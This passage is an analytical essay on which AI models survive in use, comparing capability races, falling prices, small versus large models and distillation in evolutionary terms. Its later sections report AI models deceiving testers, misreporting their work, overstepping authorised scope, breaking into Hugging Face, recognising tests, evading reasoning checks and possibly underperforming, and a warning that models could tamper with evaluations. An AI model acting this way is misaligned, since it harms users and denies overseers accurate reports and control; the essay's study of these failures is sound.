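Even an unlikely danger can justify precautions. Müller and colleagues want immediate regulation because the worst outcome is the collapse of society. Boudry distrusts such appeals to precaution, which he thinks have done great harm by holding back nuclear power and vaccines, but he too would ban the release of self-replicating AI. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and uncontrolled evolution until someone can measure it. They propose assessing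 the whole system in which a model runs to find out whether it has become able to evolve.

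## Which AI systems survive in use

People's choices between AI systems are the main form of selection on AI at present. If people always chose the most capable system, developers would be in an arms race. If they chose whatever did the job for the least money, AI development would look more like the streamlining of ocean bacteria. There is good evidence of both kinds of choice.

### What could count as fitness

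Biologists measure an organism's fitness by counting its descendants. AI models have no exact equivalent, but four measures are reasonable substitutes: how many copies of a model are running, how many tokens (short pieces of text) it reads and writes, how much revenue it earns, and whether its developer pays for a successor.

These measures can give different rankings. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its most capable models Astra and a cheaper line Sol. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), a million tokens of output cost $40 from GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 from GPT-6.2 Sol. If Sol wrote three times as many tokens as Astra, it would still bring in only $30 for every $40 that Astra earned.

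User counts are even less informative. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users for the company's products, not for one particular model. In October 2026, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide. A decision like that can make a model very common even if few users would have picked it.

Having a successor is the closest match to biological fitness, but useful traits also pass between models that are not parent and offspring. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained these two cheaper models with methods similar to those used for GPT-6 Astra, released earlier the same month. A training method can therefore remain in use after the models that first used it are retired.

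### Evidence of an arms race

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capabilities index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. This makes each answer more expensive. Among models that don't do this, the highest score rose by only 6 points a year.

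No model keeps the record for long. Thirteen models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and on average each was overtaken after 53 days. The longest lead lasted 104 days. But OpenAI made ten of the thirteen, and in seven of the twelve changes of leader, one OpenAI model overtook another, which is not much like one species driving out another. Some of the changes may also be noise. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 by 0.8 points, but the margin of error on each score was about three points either way.

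Epoch AI's data also allow a version of Daniel McShea's test for fossils, which checks whether the minimum rises. The lowest score in the table was 54 among models released in 2023, 87 for 2024, 128 for 2025 and 142 for the first eight months of 2026. A rise like that would be good evidence of a driven trend in fossils, but it is weak evidence here because Epoch AI chooses which models to include. In 2023 and 2024 the table included models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In 2026 the smallest model whose name gives its size has 31 billion. People may still be using many tiny models that nobody puts through these tests.

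Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than the year before. Much of this goes on data centres, which run small models as well as large ones. The spending therefore shows that companies expect people to use a lot of AI, but not necessarily that they expect the largest models to win.

### The same ability for less

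The price of a given level of ability has meanwhile fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of running benchmarks on models released at different times, and found that the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Some of the fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. They estimated that better algorithms alone cut the price by a factor of about three each year. They also found that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, so the best available ability can get more expensive even as the price of a given ability falls.

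Epoch AI estimates that better software also cuts the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about sixfold each year. Developers can use that saving to build a better model or a cheaper one. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. GPT-5 still scores 12 points higher on the index. OpenAI had got more from the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason, than from making the model bigger. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more computing power again, so the drop may have been temporary.

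In *Densing law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025) defined a model's density as the estimated number of parameters a standard reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. They found that the highest density among models anyone can download doubled about every three and a half months. That is almost elevenfold a year, so performance that took 100 billion parameters one year would take about 9 billion the next. But the measure depends on benchmarks, so a small model trained heavily on similar questions would look denser than it is.

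The capabilities index gives a rough check on how quickly cheaper models catch up. Each model on the left of this table is a smaller or lower-tier version that scored about as well as a previous record holder.

| Lower-tier or small model | Score | Earlier record-holder | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 126.9 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 16 |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 145.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 4 |
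| GPT-5.4 Mini (March 2026) | 149.3 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (April 2026) | 145.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026) | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 5 |

These examples are hand-picked, and the margins of error could shift each gap by a few months. Still, the pattern is fairly clear. For a short time, only an expensive model can do certain work, and then a cheaper one can do it too.

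In autumn 2026, companies continued to release both cheaper models and new flagships. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Sol as close to GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price per token. In November, three American companies released new flagships within ten days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models released between 9 and 18 November, priced from $4.50 to $40 per million output tokens. The most expensive models don't always do best. In Anthropic's own results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of automating tasks, by 53.9% to 51.4%, at a quarter of Fable's price (half once an introductory offer ended).

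Flagship models are also becoming cheaper to use. Both Anthropic and OpenAI cut the token prices of their top models by 20% in November. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The price cut explains only part of that saving. If the mix of input and output tokens stayed the same, the new model must have used less than 42% as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra. This is a bit like the bird brains that hold more neurons per gram, in that users did not have to choose between more ability and lower costs.

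### What a finished job costs

A model's price per token is a poor guide to what a task will cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. The two models have the same list prices, so most of the gap must come from how many tokens each one used, and perhaps from discounts for text already processed. The comparison somewhat favours OpenAI, which ran Fable at its maximum reasoning level and Astra at "xhigh". Nine of the 122 tasks didn't count towards Fable's score.

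What matters to a buyer is the cost of each success:

cost per successful task = (price of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding test, at about a fifth of the cost per task. The coverage gives no absolute success rates or prices per attempt, so the numbers below are invented to fit that claim. Suppose Astra costs $5 an attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while Sol costs $1 and succeeds 59.5% of the time. The last row adds a harder kind of job, on which Sol succeeds only 40% of the time and Astra still succeeds 60% of the time.

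| Model | Price of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success, free checking | Cost per success, $20 checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | $5 | 60% | $8.33 | $41.67 |
| Sol, similar job | $1 | 59.5% | $1.68 | $35.29 |
| Sol, harder job | $1 | 40% | $2.50 | $52.50 |

On the first kind of job, Sol is better value unless checking an attempt costs more than $475. On the harder job, Astra becomes better value once checking costs more than $7, the price of perhaps a few minutes of a professional's time. Greater ability therefore matters a lot when the gap between the models is large and a lawyer has to read the work, but hardly at all when the gap is small and a computer can check the answer. The formula leaves out the damage from unnoticed mistakes, and including it would favour the more reliable model.

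The best amount of intelligence depends on the job, as in the cost-benefit model of brains. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) make this case for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of steps using tools such as a web browser. The paper argues that most of these steps are narrow and repetitive. It puts the cost of running a model with 7 billion parameters at a tenth to a thirtieth of that of one with 70 to 175 billion. For three existing agents, the researchers estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the requests sent to large ones.

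Those shares are estimates that nobody tested by swapping the models and counting failures. Belcak and most of the others work for Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on and gains if more people use AI of any size. But their proposal to let a small model do the routine steps and call a large one for the rest is sensible. On the harder job above, trying Sol first and passing its failures to Astra would cost $6.67 per success instead of $8.33, if Astra can do everything that Sol can and checking is free. If each check cost $20, this approach would cost $60 per success, which is more than using Astra from the start.

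### What people actually use

Usage data would be the most direct evidence of what selection favours, but companies publish little of it. The best public source is *State of AI* (2025), in which Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues analysed more than 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models. Price had surprisingly little effect. A model that was 10% cheaper had less than 1% more use. Among downloadable models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share, while those with 15 to 70 billion gained it.

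That counts against the simplest argument for small models. If people mainly wanted low prices, the smallest models should have been gaining ground. However, better models cost more, so comparing prices with use can't separate the effect of price from that of quality. OpenRouter's data also leave out anyone who runs a small model on their own computer, and being able to do that is one of the main reasons to choose a small model. Its customers are developers, who may care more about quality than most people do.

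IBTimes UK reports that many OpenAI employees turn to Sol first for both technical and non-technical work, though the claim comes from OpenAI, which sells Sol. The employees presumably don't pay for either Sol or the most capable model, so they may be choosing Sol for speed. Their choice suggests that even people with easy access to the most capable model don't want it for everything.

### Whether small models depend on large ones

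Small models may be doing well partly because large ones exist. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so the smaller model benefits from money already spent on the larger one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter model. The model solved 47% of the problems from a hard school mathematics competition after training by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, and 72.6% after training instead on worked answers from DeepSeek's much larger model, R1.

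So the small model did far better when it learned from a teacher than on its own, at least with that much training. But distillation takes extra compute if the teacher has to be trained first. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that it makes sense when a suitable teacher already exists or will train several small models. A developer who has no teacher and needs only one small model does better to train it directly.

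Distilled models depend on their teachers much as the bacteria without catalase depend on their neighbours to remove hydrogen peroxide. But those bacteria need helpers nearby all their lives, whereas a distilled model keeps working if its teacher disappears. The loss would affect later generations of small models, which would have no better teacher to learn from.

Heavy copying could also discourage developers from building large models, since a cheap imitation might take the customers who would have paid for the next one. OpenAI seems to worry about this. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, the blogger thezvi quotes the company as saying it has strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement of GPT-6 Sol and Luna whether it distilled them from Astra. If it did, each Sol partly descends from an Astra, and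 it would be a mistake to count them as rivals.

### Unfamiliar problems

A large model might also justify its cost by handling unfamiliar situations better, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis claims large brains do. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues tested something like this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2025). They added an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems, for example that some of the kiwi fruit were smaller than average. The right answer stayed the same, but many models subtracted the small fruit. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, a small model, and by 17.5 for o1-preview, an expensive reasoning model.

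This fits the idea that more expensive models are more robust, but o1-preview differed from Phi-3-mini in its training as well as its size, and both date from 2024. The result also shows that an expensive model can do worse after a change that wouldn't trouble most adults.

More recently, however, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They tested 14 models on two sets of tasks, measuring whether each model gave consistent results when it repeated a task, coped with small changes to it, failed in predictable ways and avoided serious harm.

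One of OpenAI's figures shows why average scores can mislead. On a test of finding information in spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If it were equally likely to get every question right, its chance of success on each attempt would be about 91% (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). More likely, it nearly always gets some questions right and often fails on others, in which case running it again on the hard ones won't help much.

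### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Developers choose which models to release before customers choose which to use. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

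Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing a job. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. In breeding, selecting for one trait can change others, as it did in the guppies bred for large brains. Training the model to persist may similarly have made it overstep, but OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it cancelled the release.

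Greater ability doesn't always bring this fault. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope than the older, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports Boudry's view that people can select for obedience and ability together. The next version got worse at staying within scope, though, so people evidently have to keep checking.

Cancelling a release also doesn't end a model's lineage. GPT-6.1 Astra never earned revenue from the public, so its fitness by that measure was zero. But OpenAI said it would keep refining the underlying model, which could shape later versions of GPT-6. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and delayed larger runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when it restarted one under stricter security requirements.

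GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI cancelled its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which is close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The release shows that people will release a model with a known fault if the rest of it is good enough. It doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standards, since the company disclosed the fault, which may have been milder than in GPT-6.1 Astra.

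The tests may also be getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading checks on its written reasoning. The blogger suspects that this lowered its scores on some tests of biological threats, whether or not it held back on purpose, but a model can also score badly because it doesn't know the answer. If AI systems can recognise tests, people will be less likely to detect selfish ones, and the chance of detection mattered most in the invented model of selfish systems.

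### AI's share in building AI

Developers increasingly use AI to make the next generation of AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work, so the exact share is uncertain, but rating errors are unlikely to explain all of such a steep rise.

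OpenAI tests for something similar, with tasks that include finding out why a research experiment failed, making a small language model train faster and improving an already trained model. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach it. The more expensive model still seems to have an advantage on this kind of work, which gives developers a reason to keep building large models even if most customers would be content with small ones.

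Even where AI does much of the research, people still decide which models to keep, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But they base those decisions partly on research results. In an analysis quoted by thezvi, OpenAI warns that a model could alter the code or results of an evaluation, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. These actions might look like ordinary work, and if reviewers missed them, they could weaken the safety measures for later models. Knowing what share of the safety tests people check themselves, without relying on a model's account of the results, would help show how much control they still have.
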